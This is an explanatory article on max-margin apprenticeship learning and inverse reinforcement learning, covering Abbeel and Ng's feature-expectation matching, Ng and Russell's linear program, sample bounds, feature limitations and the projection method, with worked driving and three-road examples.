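# Max-margin apprenticeship learning: matching an expert's feature expectations and recovering rewards from fixed data

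## Learning what an expert wants from what the expert does

Max-margin apprenticeship learning, introduced in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), teaches a machine a task by showing it an expert at work. The learner is not told what counts as doing the task well. It searches for a scoring rule under which the expert outscores every way of acting it has found so far, trains a new way of acting to score well under that rule, and repeats until no rule puts the expert clearly ahead.

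Abbeel and Ng's main example is highway driving. A driver keeps a safe distance from the car in front, stays away from the kerb and far from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and tries not to change lanes too often. These aims conflict all the time, and a competent driver resolves the conflicts without much thought. An engineer programming a car in the usual way has to resolve them in advance with numbers, deciding, for example, how many metres of following distance one lane change is worth. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed he could write those numbers down with confidence. They grant that the goal may be easy to state in English, perhaps as "personal happiness", but it is hard to express as a function of where the cars are. In their experience with robots, and in that of engineers they spoke to in industry, people end up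 adjusting the numbers by hand until the machine behaves as they want.

Demonstrating the task is much easier. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of the expert's states and actions, and the problem is how to use it.

### Markov decision processes

The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It divides the task into steps. At each step the world is in some state, the agent picks an action, and chance picks the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a driving simulator, a program that stands in for the real road by computing what happens after each action. In their simulator a car travels at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, so it keeps running up behind somebody. As an MDP it has these parts:

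- a set of states S, which describe the car's lane and the traffic near it;
- a set of actions A, of which there are five: steer to one of the three lanes, or drive off the road on the left or on the right;
- transition probabilities P, which determine how the scene changes over the next tenth of a second;
- a distribution D over starting states;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which shrinks a reward for every step it lies in the future (at γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one);
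- a reward function R, which gives each state a score.

Abbeel and Ng write an MDP without a reward as MDP\R. The driving simulator is an example, since it computes where the cars go but doesn't mark collisions as bad. One of the driving styles they demonstrated in it was to hit as many other cars as possible.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, "always steer to the right lane" is a policy. A rollout is a recorded run of a policy in the environment or a simulator, used to see what the policy does. For instance, one can run the right-lane policy for two simulated minutes, or 1,200 steps, and count the collisions.

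For a simpler example of values, suppose the road has two lanes and no traffic, and at every step the car chooses its lane for the next step. Each step in the right lane earns a reward of 1, each step in the left lane earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The value of a policy in a given state is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onward. If the policy always chooses the right lane, its value for a car starting in that lane is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. A car starting in the left lane earns 0 on the first step and is in the right lane from the next step on, so the value there is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

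The action-value is the value of taking a given action now and following the policy afterward. If a car in the right lane moves left once and then goes back to keeping right, the action-value of moving left is 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. Staying in the right lane is worth 10, so moving left is a mistake under this reward. A policy is optimal if, in every state, no action has a higher action-value than the one the policy picks.

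Both sums used the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that reinforcement learning searches for a good policy by trial and error when the reward is available, and that almost all of its algorithms involve estimating values of this kind. But in apprenticeship learning the reward is unknown.

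### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

Demonstrations can be used in two main ways, which *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) treats as the two major classes of imitation learning. The direct one is behavioural cloning, which trains a model, such as a neural network, on recorded states and the expert's actions in them, so that it predicts the expert's action from the state. This is ordinary supervised learning. It needs no reward or simulator, and it is often good enough. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, policies trained on human demonstrations have solved tasks that the competing reinforcement learning methods could not.

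Its weakness is that the training data cover only the states the expert visited. If a robot hand closes slightly off-centre, the camera shows a scene that no demonstration contains, and the policy has to extrapolate. A poor guess leads to a scene even less like the demonstrations, and then to a worse guess. Gammelli and colleagues call this covariate shift, a mismatch between the data a policy was trained on and the data it meets in use. One remedy, the DAGGER algorithm, lets the learner act, has the expert label each state the learner reached with the right action, and retrains on those labels. This works as long as the expert is still available and it is acceptable to run a half-trained policy.

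Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from the expert's behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning then uses that reward to learn a policy. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the problem as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour.

Learning the expert's reward, rather than only copying the expert's actions, can help when circumstances change. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly and has some of an expert's routes to learn from. A cloned policy may have learned to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't help at a junction the expert never passed. If the robot has instead learned that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can plan a route through streets that appear in no demonstration. Abbeel and Ng make the same point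 about highway driving. Earlier researchers had taught a robot arm by rewarding it for staying close to a demonstrated path, which suits a task that consists of following a path. On a highway the traffic is different every time, so the exact path the expert took before may be blocked by another vehicle.

An action copied from an expert fits the circumstances in which the expert took it, but a learner that has the expert's reward can choose a different action when the circumstances change. The same reward can also be used by a learner with a different body, such as a robot that brakes and steers differently from a human driver, for which the human's best policy may not be the best. Abbeel and Ng go further and say that all of reinforcement learning rests on the presupposition that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". "Presupposition" is a fair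 word, because the transfer has conditions. The features that mattered to the expert in the old setting have to be the ones that matter in the new one. The learner also needs the right reward and some way to plan with it, usually a model of the environment or a simulator, and planning takes far more computation than predicting an action.

### Ng and Russell's linear program

Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, according to the forum LessWrong. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) turned it into a problem a computer could solve. Their simplest case assumes a finite set of states, known transition probabilities, and an expert whose action in every state is known and optimal. The only unknown is R, which in this case is a list of numbers, one for each state.

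Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, set out the derivation in full. Let P_E be the table of transition probabilities when the expert's action is taken in every state, with one row for each current state and one column for each next state. Let P_a be the same table for some other action a. The Bellman equation for the expert's values V, and its solution, are

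V = R + γ P_E V, and so V = (I − γ P_E)⁻¹ R,

where I is the identity matrix. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, the expert's action leads on average to next states at least as valuable as any other action would: P_E V ≥ P_a V. Substituting for V gives the condition on the reward:

(P_E − P_a)(I − γ P_E)⁻¹ R ≥ 0, in every state and for every other action a.

Everything here except R is known, and R enters only linearly. The rewards that could explain the expert are therefore the solutions of a set of linear inequalities, which makes them easy to search for.

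On the two-lane road, with an expert who always keeps right, the condition reduces to R(right) ≥ R(left). The original reward of 1 for right and 0 for left satisfies it, but so do 1 and 0.9, 5 and 5, and 0 and 0. The all-zero reward is a problem in every MDP. Every policy scores zero under it, so the expert is optimal, but so is a driver who swerves at random. Any constant reward has the same defect. More demonstrations don't help, because zero satisfies the inequalities whatever the expert does. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* treats this degeneracy, the existence of many rewards for which the same behaviour is optimal, as a key issue for all three of its algorithms.

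Ng and Russell's answer was to choose, among the rewards that satisfy the condition, one that makes the expert's choices stand out. In each state, take the gap between the expected next-state value of the expert's action and that of the next-best action. Add up the gaps over all states and make the total as large as possible. Two additions keep the answer sensible. Doubling every reward doubles every gap, so the program needs a limit R_max on the size of any reward. And since a simple explanation seems preferable to a complicated one, a penalty pushes the rewards of most states to zero:

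maximise Σ_s min_a [(P_E(s) − P_a(s))(I − γ P_E)⁻¹ R] − λ Σ_s |R(s)|,

subject to the optimality condition and to |R(s)| ≤ R_max. Here P_E(s) is the row of P_E for state s, the minimum runs over the actions the expert did not take, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is a linear program, a type of problem for which fast and reliable solvers exist.

With R_max = 1, the objective for the two-lane road is 2(R(right) − R(left)) − λ(|R(right)| + |R(left)|). For any λ below 2, the best rewards are 1 for the right lane and −1 for the left. Above 2, the penalty outweighs the gap, and the solver returns zero for both lanes, which the program was supposed to exclude. Zhu and colleagues derive the general threshold and suggest searching for a λ just below it.

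The −1 comes from the preference for wide gaps, which Ng and Russell offer as a natural heuristic, not a fact about experts. The expert never showed any dislike of the left lane, since an expert who found it almost as good as the right one would have driven in exactly the same way.

The heuristic can still recover a reward fairly close to the true one. Zhu and colleagues ran the program on a 16 × 16 grid in which each move had a 10 per cent chance of going in a random direction, and gave it the complete optimal policy. The program took 1.65 seconds, and the recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one. A similarity of 1 means that two rewards differ at most in scale, and a random reward should score about 0. The best actions under the two rewards agreed in 94 per cent of the squares. The constraints make the expert's policy optimal under the recovered reward, so the other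 6 per cent are presumably ties, where a second action does equally well.

Those conditions were favorable. A real expert may pursue one goal and then another that conflicts with it, in which case probably only a zero reward makes the whole recording optimal. Zhu and colleagues deal with this by cutting the recording into stretches with one goal each and solving for each stretch separately. In their test, they gave the program the cut points.

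Ng and Russell's third algorithm, the closest ancestor of the 2004 method, drops the assumption that the expert's whole policy is known and works from sampled trajectories. The reward becomes a weighted sum of features, R = w · φ, where each feature φ is a number that describes a state, such as whether the car is in the right lane, and the reward weights w determine how much each feature counts. Jordan Alexander describes the procedure in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). It starts from a random policy and uses a linear program to find weights under which the expert outscores the policies generated so far. Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for those weights, and that policy is added to the comparison in the next round. In Alexander's account, the algorithm simply stops after a large number of rounds. The comparison is now between whole policies instead of single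 actions, so the "margin" in max-margin apprenticeship learning is the amount by which the expert outscores the best competing policy under given reward weights. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) call the algorithm not very practical or efficient, but an important first step.

Abbeel and Ng kept the comparison between policies but changed the goal to finding a policy that performs about as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward. They proved that their method finds such a policy if that reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, but noted that it may never recover the reward itself. Any method in this family therefore raises two separate questions, whether a learner can do as well as the expert without knowing the reward and whether it can learn the reward.

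A learner can match an expert's performance without recovering the expert's reward. Suppose the expert always keeps right on a two-lane road. One learner receives a reward of 1 per step in the right lane and −1 in the left, while another receives 1 and 0.9. Both keep right, exactly as the expert does, so both match the expert's score whatever the expert's reward is. Now suppose a slow lorry is in the right lane, and staying behind it reduces the reward by 0.5 per step. The first learner stays there because 0.5 is better than −1, but the second moves left because 0.9 is better than 0.5.

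## Feature expectations and why matching them is enough

Both learners on the two-lane road earned the same score as the expert because they spent as much time in each lane. Abbeel and Ng generalise this. They describe a policy by how much of each feature it accumulates, and look for one whose totals are close to the expert's.

Suppose there are k features, each with a value between 0 and 1 in every state, and let φ(s) be the list of all k values in state s. The feature expectations of a policy π are

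μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + ...] = E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)],

where E is the average over the starting state and over all the later chance events. The result is a list of k numbers. The name is a "somewhat misleading" abbreviation, according to Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, because these are discounted totals over a whole run and not the values to expect at any one moment. On the two-lane road, with one feature for each lane and γ = 0.9, a driver who starts in the right lane and stays there has μ = (10, 0). One who starts in the left lane and moves over at once has μ = (9, 1).

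If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, R = w · φ, the value of a policy follows directly:

value of π = E[Σ γ^t R(s_t)] = E[Σ γ^t w · φ(s_t)] = w · E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)] = w · μ(π).

The weights are the same at every step, so they factor out of the sum and the average. With rewards of 1 for the right lane and 0.9 for the left, the driver who starts on the left earns 9 + 0.9 = 9.9. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value under every choice of weights, even if they rarely take the same actions. The same holds for features φ(s, a) that depend on the action as well as the state. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (Ambainis and Lim, 2025) uses that form in a version of the method for quantum computers.

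### Three roads

An even simpler task has only one state. Every day a driver makes the same trip and picks one of three roads. The features are the time the chosen road saves and its safety, and γ is 0.5. Since 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2, a driver who always takes the same road accumulates twice that road's features.

| Road | Features (time saved, safety) | μ for a driver who always takes it |
|---|---|---|
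| Fast | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Slow | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Middle | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.8) |

The expert takes the fast road 70 per cent of the time and the slow road 30 per cent. An average day then has features (0.7, 0.3), so μ_E = (1.4, 0.6).

### The matching inequality

Suppose a learner has found a policy π whose feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε. Here ‖x‖₂ is the ordinary length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. The expert's reward is w* · φ, and nobody knows w*. Abbeel and Ng assume only that ‖w*‖₁ ≤ 1, meaning that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. With features between 0 and 1, this keeps every reward between −1 and 1. The rest takes three steps:

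1. The difference in value between the two policies is |w* · μ(π) − w* · μ_E| = |w* · (μ(π) − μ_E)|.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ‖w*‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂.
3. The length ‖w*‖₂ is never more than ‖w*‖₁, because squaring the sum of the absolute values gives the sum of the squares plus cross terms that can't be negative. So ‖w*‖₂ ≤ 1, and the difference is at most ε.

For example, a learner who takes the fast road 65 per cent of the time and the slow road otherwise has μ = (1.3, 0.7), at a distance of 0.14 from the expert's μ. If the expert cares only about time, the learner scores 1.3 against the expert's 1.4, a loss of 0.1. If the expert values time and safety equally, the learner loses nothing. The loss is at most 0.14 for any allowed weights.

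Gammelli and colleagues assume ‖w*‖₂ ≤ 1 instead, which allows more weight vectors. Rewards can then exceed 1, contrary to what they say, because two features with weights of 0.7 each can produce a reward of 1.4. The inequality still holds, since it uses only the length of w*. It is also tight under this assumption, because the loss equals ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖₂ when w* has length 1 and points in the direction of μ_E − μ(π). So a learner who knows only the maximum length of w* can't guarantee a loss of at most ε without matching the expert's feature expectations to within ε.

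How small ε has to be depends on the discount factor. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 in the three-roads example, where γ = 0.5, and 100 when γ = 0.99. A loss of 0.1 is therefore 5 per cent of the maximum in the three-roads example, but only 0.1 per cent when γ = 0.99.

The inequality bounds the difference in both directions, so, as Syed and Schapire point out, the learner is sure to do almost as well as the expert but can't do much better. They tested this in a driving simulator with an expert who drove slowly and tried to hit other cars and leave the road. A version of Abbeel and Ng's method learned to collide 2.23 times a second, exactly as often as the expert.

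### Mixing policies

No single road matches the expert's feature expectations. The closest is the middle road, at a distance of 0.63. But the learner can choose at random once, before the first trip, taking the fast road forever with probability 0.7 or the slow road forever with probability 0.3. Its feature expectations are then 0.7 × (2, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 2) = (1.4, 0.6), the same as the expert's.

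This works in any MDP. If the learner picks policy π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise at the start of each run, and follows it for the whole run, the mixture's feature expectations are λ μ(π₁) + (1 − λ) μ(π₂). Every point on the line segment between two reachable points is then reachable, so the reachable set is convex. For the three roads, this set is the triangle with corners (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0.8, 0.8), and the expert is on the edge between fast and slow. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point reached by mixing policies can be reached by mixing at most k + 1 of them.

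The coin flip that chooses between policies has to come at the start. Suppose one policy passes a stopped lorry on the left and another passes it on the right. A driver who picks one in advance and sticks to it misses the lorry, but a driver who flips the coin again every tenth of a second may well hit it. The three roads are a special case because there is only one state, so a daily coin flip gives the same average as a single one.

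For any particular reward, mixing has no advantage, because at least one policy in the mixture does at least as well as the mixture. If only time matters, always taking the fast road scores 2, while the expert scores 1.4. If only safety matters, always taking the slow road scores 2, while the expert scores 0.6. The learner doesn't know which reward applies, but the mixture matches the expert under both. It matches only on average, because a learner who flips once stays on the same road, while this expert changes roads from day to day.

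### Estimating the expert's totals from demonstrations

In practice the learner has to estimate μ_E from recorded trajectories. Abbeel and Ng add up the discounted features along each of m trajectories and take the average:

μ̂_E = (1/m) Σ_i Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t^(i)),

where s_t^(i) is the state at step t of trajectory i. If the expert's first five trips are fast, fast, slow, fast, fast, this trajectory contributes (1 + 0.5 + 0.125 + 0.0625, 0.25), or about (1.69, 0.25). That is well off the true (1.4, 0.6), but the errors tend to cancel over many trajectories.

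Recordings must also be finite. Everything from step H onward adds at most γ^H/(1 − γ) to any feature, so stopping at H = log_γ(ε(1 − γ)) leaves out at most ε. For ε = 0.1, this requires 5 steps at γ = 0.5 and 688 steps at γ = 0.99.

Abbeel and Ng prove that the learner comes within ε of the expert's performance with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of trajectories satisfies

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ).

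The proof splits ε into two halves, one for the error in the estimate and one for the learner's failure to match the estimate exactly. It bounds the error in the estimate with Hoeffding's inequality, which says that if m independent numbers all lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average differs from its expected value by more than τ is at most 2 exp(−2τ²m). A feature's discounted total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying it by 1 − γ puts it between 0 and 1. The probability that any of the k scaled feature averages is off by more than τ is at most k times this bound, or 2k exp(−2τ²m).

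If every feature total is within ε/(2√k) of its true value, the whole list is within ε/2. After the rescaling, this corresponds to τ = (1 − γ)ε/(2√k), and the probability of failure becomes 2k exp(−(ε(1 − γ))² m/(2k)). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

For the three roads, with k = 2, γ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 4/0.05² × log 80 = 1,600 × 4.38, or about 7,000 trajectories. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, because the learner estimates k averages rather than the right action in each state. A road network with a million junctions would need no more trajectories than these three roads, as long as two features were enough to describe it.

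Seven thousand demonstrations is a lot for such a simple task, but real tasks seem to need far fewer than the bound suggests. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a grid of 16,384 squares with 64 features. For the same accuracy, 5 per cent of the maximum possible value, the formula gives about 400,000 trajectories, but the learner came close to the expert's performance with only a few. They used a single two-minute recording for each driving style. Hoeffding's inequality allows for totals that vary over their whole range from one trajectory to the next, and an expert's trajectories are usually more alike.

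Syed and Schapire prove a bound for their algorithm in which k, the number of features, appears only inside the logarithm, and they believe the same analysis applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Syed and Schapire's bound has a constant nine times larger than Abbeel and Ng's, so it is smaller only when k is greater than nine.

The average can still be inaccurate when the sample is small. In *Bootstrapping Apprenticeship Learning*, Boularias and Chaib-Draa studied two later algorithms that use the same kind of average and found the learned policies highly sensitive to errors in it. They say the average works well only if the demonstrations cover all the states or the transitions are nearly deterministic. This doesn't contradict the bound, which gives no guarantee for a sample of five trajectories. They also note that the average makes no use of the transition probabilities, even when the learner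 knows them.

### When the features miss something

More demonstrations can't help if the expert cares about something that no feature describes. Suppose the learner records time saved but not safety. The expert's total for time is 1.4, which the learner can match by mixing the fast and middle roads half and half. The mixture's full feature expectations are (1.4, 0.4), against the expert's (1.4, 0.6). With true weights of (0.6, 0.8), the mixture's value is 0.16 lower than the expert's, even though the two match exactly on the recorded feature.

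Abbeel and Ng show that the possible loss is proportional to the size of what the features leave out. Write the true reward as w* · φ(s) + r(s), where r(s) is the part the features can't express and has magnitude at most r_max. Any policy's total discounted reward from this part lies between −r_max/(1 − γ) and r_max/(1 − γ), so it adds at most 2r_max/(1 − γ) to the difference between two policies. At γ = 0.99, a missing part of 0.01 per step can reduce the value by up to 2, when the maximum possible value is about 100. That is tolerable, but r_max may be much larger, and we can't determine its size from the demonstrations alone.

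Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, give an example in which the worst possible policy matches the expert perfectly. Five squares in a row have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner's only feature is whether it is in the middle square. The expert walks to the right end and then alternates between the last two squares. A learner that walks to the left end and alternates there spends exactly as much time in the middle square, so its feature expectations match the expert's. A teacher who knows about this limitation can get a better result by demonstrating a worse policy, which alternates between the middle square and the one to its right. The only other simple policy that matches this demonstration alternates between the middle square and the one to its left, which is bad but not the worst possible.

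Haug and colleagues also measure how much the learner is missing. They scale the true weights to length 1 and define the teaching risk ρ as the length of the part of w* that lies in directions the learner's features don't register. If the learner sees some of the true features exactly and none of the others, and matches the ones it sees to within ε, its true loss is less than

ε + ρ × (the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies).

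ρ is 1, its maximum, in the row of squares and 0.8 for the driver who records only time saved. The bound can be very loose. For that driver it is about 2.3 even with a perfect match, although no two policies differ by more than 0.48 in true value. Calculating ρ also requires the true weights, which a teacher may know but the learner doesn't.

If every combination of state and action has its own feature, which Abbeel and Ng mention as the extreme case, any reward is a weighted sum of the features. But k is then the number of states times the number of actions, so the sample bound now depends on the number of states. On the grid, with four actions per square, the bound rises from 400,000 trajectories to almost 800 million. The designer has to find a short list of features that still covers what the expert cares about, and *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls specifying a complete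 set "challenging and often unrealistic".

*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) automated part of this work. Its algorithm, FIRL, starts with a large pool of simple features and alternates between finding a reward that explains the expert's actions and fitting a decision tree to that reward. The branches of the tree combine simple features, such as "fast" and "in the right lane", into new ones for the next round. FIRL drops features that don't help predict the reward.

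They compared FIRL with the original method on a simulated highway. In one of the two driving styles, called "lawful," the expert drives fast except in the right lane. No weighted sum of separate speed and lane features can express this preference, because going fast changes the reward by the same amount in every lane. The table also includes maximum margin planning, a later relative of Abbeel and Ng's method that uses a weighted sum too.

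| Lawful driving | Actions predicted wrongly | Distance from expert's feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |
| Original method | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 |
| Random baseline | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.05 |

The original method did barely better than the random baseline, and the methods ranked in the same order for the other driving style, an "outlaw" who slows down only near police cars. Adding features isn't enough by itself. Levine and colleagues also tried a version of maximum margin planning that builds new features without discarding any, and it did no better than the plain version. They attribute this to the many irrelevant features in the pool.

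This was a hard test for the original method. Its guarantee applies to the road on which the expert drove, but the videos accompanying the comparison show the learned policies on a new stretch of highway. The learner depends there on a reward that transfers, which Abbeel and Ng never guaranteed.

FIRL is also limited because it assumes that the expert acts optimally. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun replaced FIRL with a probabilistic method that learns a nonlinear reward and estimates how relevant each feature is. Both methods start from features supplied by a person, whereas some later methods learn the features with a neural network.

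## The max-margin loop and the projection method

In the three-roads example, one can list every policy and solve for the mixture that matches the expert. This is infeasible for larger tasks, because an MDP with |S| states and |A| actions has |A|^|S| deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. Abbeel and Ng's grid, with 16,384 squares and four actions, has 4^16384 of them. Their algorithm instead builds a short list of useful policies, adding one per round.

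### The six steps

The algorithm needs an MDP without a reward, the features φ, the expert's feature expectations μ_E (in practice an estimate), a tolerance ε, and a reinforcement learning method that finds an optimal policy for any reward. Abbeel and Ng give the following steps:

1. Pick any policy π₀, compute its feature expectations μ₀, and set i = 1.
2. Find the reward weights w_i, of length at most 1, under which the expert outscores the best policy on the list by the widest margin t_i:
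 t_i = max over ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 of min over j < i of w · (μ_E − μ_j).
3. If t_i ≤ ε, stop.
4. Use reinforcement learning to find a policy π_i that is optimal for the reward w_i · φ.
5. Compute or estimate its feature expectations μ_i.
6. Add π_i to the list, increase i by 1, and go back to step 2.

The output is the whole list of policies.

Step 2, the inverse reinforcement learning step, produces a guess at the expert's reward. Step 4 finds the best policy for that reward, which scores at least as well under it as the expert does. Once this policy is on the list, the old weights no longer score the expert above every policy listed, so the next round has to find different weights.

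In the three-road example, μ_E = (1.4, 0.6), and the loop starts from "always the middle road", with μ₀ = (0.8, 0.8). The expert is compared with only this one policy, so the best weights point from μ₀ to μ_E. Dividing the difference, (0.6, −0.2), by its length, 0.632, gives w₁ = (0.95, −0.32). These weights only describe how the expert differs from someone who always takes the middle road, which is why they oddly treat safety as bad. The fast road scores 1.90 under these weights, the middle road 0.51 and the slow road −0.63, so π₁ is "always the fast road".

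In round 2 the expert has to beat both the middle road and the fast road. The widest margin is 0.166, at w₂ = (0.55, 0.83), where the expert scores 1.28 and the two policies on the list score 1.11 each. These weights favour safety by three to two, although the expert takes the fast road 70 per cent of the time. The closest mixture of the two policies to the expert is 42 per cent fast and 58 per cent middle, with feature expectations of (1.31, 0.46). It falls short of the expert by 0.09 in time and 0.14 in safety, and w₂ favours safety because it points in the direction of this shortfall. The slow road scores 1.66 under w₂ and joins the list.

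In round 3, no weights put the expert ahead of all three roads. The fast road beats the expert if time counts for more than safety, and the slow road does if safety counts for more. With equal weights, the expert ties with both and beats the middle road, so the margin is 0. The margin is also 0 for the zero vector and for every vector between it and (0.71, 0.71), the equal weights of length 1. The loop stops here, with equal weights and no reward at all tied as solutions to step 2.

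### The expert on one side, every earlier policy on the other

Step 2 can be written as an optimisation problem with constraints: maximise t subject to

w · μ_E ≥ w · μ_j + t for every policy j on the list, and ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1.

Ng and Russell limited the size of each reward separately, which kept their program linear. The max-margin method limits the length of w, which involves squares, so it needs a quadratic programming solver.

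It is also the problem that a support vector machine (SVM) solves. An SVM is a standard method for classifying points. Given points with the label +1 and points with the label −1, it finds the flat boundary that separates them with the widest gap. Here μ_E is the only point with the label +1, and the feature expectations of all the policies on the list have the label −1. The weights w_i are the direction at right angles to the boundary, and t_i is the full width of the gap. As long as the gap is positive, one can solve the usual SVM form,

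minimise ‖u‖₂² subject to u · (μ_E − μ_j) ≥ 1 for every j,

and then set w = u/‖u‖₂ and t = 1/‖u‖₂. In round 2 on the three roads, u is (3.33, 5), with length 6.01, which gives the margin of 0.166 again.

The margin t_i is also the distance between the expert's feature expectations and the closest the learner can get by mixing its policies. Let μ̄ be the point closest to μ_E among all mixtures of the policies on the list. Under any weights w, the best policy on the list scores at least as well as this mixture, so the expert's margin is at most w · (μ_E − μ̄). For weights of length 1 or less, this is at most ‖μ_E − μ̄‖₂, and the unit-length weights that point from μ̄ to μ_E reach that limit. The stopping test in step 3 therefore checks the condition that the matching inequality needs.

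The direction of w becomes harder to determine as the learner's feature expectations approach the expert's. Ambainis and Lim prove that if a solver finds weights whose margin is within a small error e of the best margin t, those weights can differ from the best ones by up to √(2e/t). With t = 0.166 and e = 0.01, this bound is 0.35, or an angle of about 20 degrees. The difference matters little for the guarantee, which concerns the policies, but it matters more to anyone who wants to read the last weights as the expert's reward.

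### Choosing one policy from the list

When the loop stops, for every reward the assumptions allow, at least one policy on the list scores no more than ε below the expert. That policy may differ from one reward to another. For example, the fast road beats the expert if only time matters but scores 0 if only safety matters.

One solution is to have a person inspect the policies and choose one. The person needs to inspect at most k + 1 policies, however long the list is, because the mixture closest to the expert needs no more than that and its best member does at least as well as the mixture. With two features, that is at most three policies, and on the three roads the fast and slow policies are enough.

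The alternative needs no human judgment. A second quadratic program finds the mixing probabilities λ_j:

minimise ‖μ_E − Σ_j λ_j μ_j‖₂² subject to λ_j ≥ 0 and Σ_j λ_j = 1.

For the three roads, it returns the same 70–30 mixture of fast and slow as before. A good inspector choosing a single policy might beat the expert. Mixing gives up that chance, but the mixture does about as well as the expert, on average, under every allowed reward.

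This learner still stays on one road forever, unlike the expert. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, showed how to turn any such mixture into a single policy with the same feature expectations. Let x_j(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that policy j takes action a in state s. The single policy then takes action a in state s with probability

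Σ_j λ_j x_j(s, a) / Σ_a' Σ_j λ_j x_j(s, a').

In words, each policy's influence on the action chosen in a state is proportional to how often that policy visits the state. For the three roads, this gives a fresh choice every day, 70 per cent fast and 30 per cent slow, which is exactly what the expert does. It also handles the stopped lorry. The car chooses at random where the two routes around the lorry divide, but once on the left it stays there, because only the policy that passes on the left visits those states. The drawback is that working out the visit counts requires a model of the environment or a great many rollouts.

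### The projection method

Abbeel and Ng also give a version that needs no quadratic program inside the loop. It replaces the closest mixture with a single running point μ̄, which starts at μ₀. After each new policy π_i, it moves μ̄ along the straight line towards μ_i and stops where it is closest to μ_E:

μ̄_i = μ̄_(i−1) + α_i (μ_i − μ̄_(i−1)), with

α_i = (μ_i − μ̄_(i−1)) · (μ_E − μ̄_(i−1)) / ‖μ_i − μ̄_(i−1)‖₂².

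The next weight vector is the remaining difference, w_(i+1) = μ_E − μ̄_i, and its length is the distance used in the stopping test. The reinforcement learning and policy evaluation steps stay the same.

The two methods agree for the first two rounds on the three roads, because with only two policies the closest mixture is on the line between them. After that, the methods differ. The table shows the weights scaled to length 1.

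| Round | Max-margin weights | Distance | Next policy | Projection weights | Distance | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.95, −0.32) | 0.632 | fast | (0.95, −0.32) | 0.632 | fast |
| 2 | (0.55, 0.83) | 0.166 | slow | (0.55, 0.83) | 0.166 | slow |
| 3 | equal or zero | 0 | stop | (0.76, 0.65) | 0.160 | fast |
| 4 | | | | (0.57, 0.82) | 0.154 | slow |

When the slow road joins the list, the max-margin method can drop the middle road at once, but the projection method can't because it has already blended the middle road into its running point. That point is 58 per cent middle road after the first update and still 56 per cent after the second. The weights then favour time and safety in turn, and each step towards the fast or slow road removes only a little of the middle one. The distance first falls below 0.1 in round 25 and below 0.01 after roughly 3,500 rounds.

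Part of this slowness comes from how the projection method updates its running mixture. By round 3 the method has found all three roads, and the mixing program from the previous section would match the expert exactly, even though the running distance is still 0.160. Syed and Schapire count this program as a final step of the projection method. One could also run it every few rounds and stop early.

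Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, recognised the projection method as a case of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which dates from 1956 and minimises a convex function over a convex set. At each step the algorithm finds the point of the set that lies furthest in the downhill direction and moves part of the way there. In apprenticeship learning, the set consists of all reachable feature expectations, and the function is half the squared distance to μ_E. The downhill direction is μ_E − μ̄, so finding the furthest point means finding the optimal policy with that direction as the reward weights, which is step 4. Zahavy and colleagues note that the name "projection method" is ironic, because Frank–Wolfe is popular for avoiding projection onto the set.

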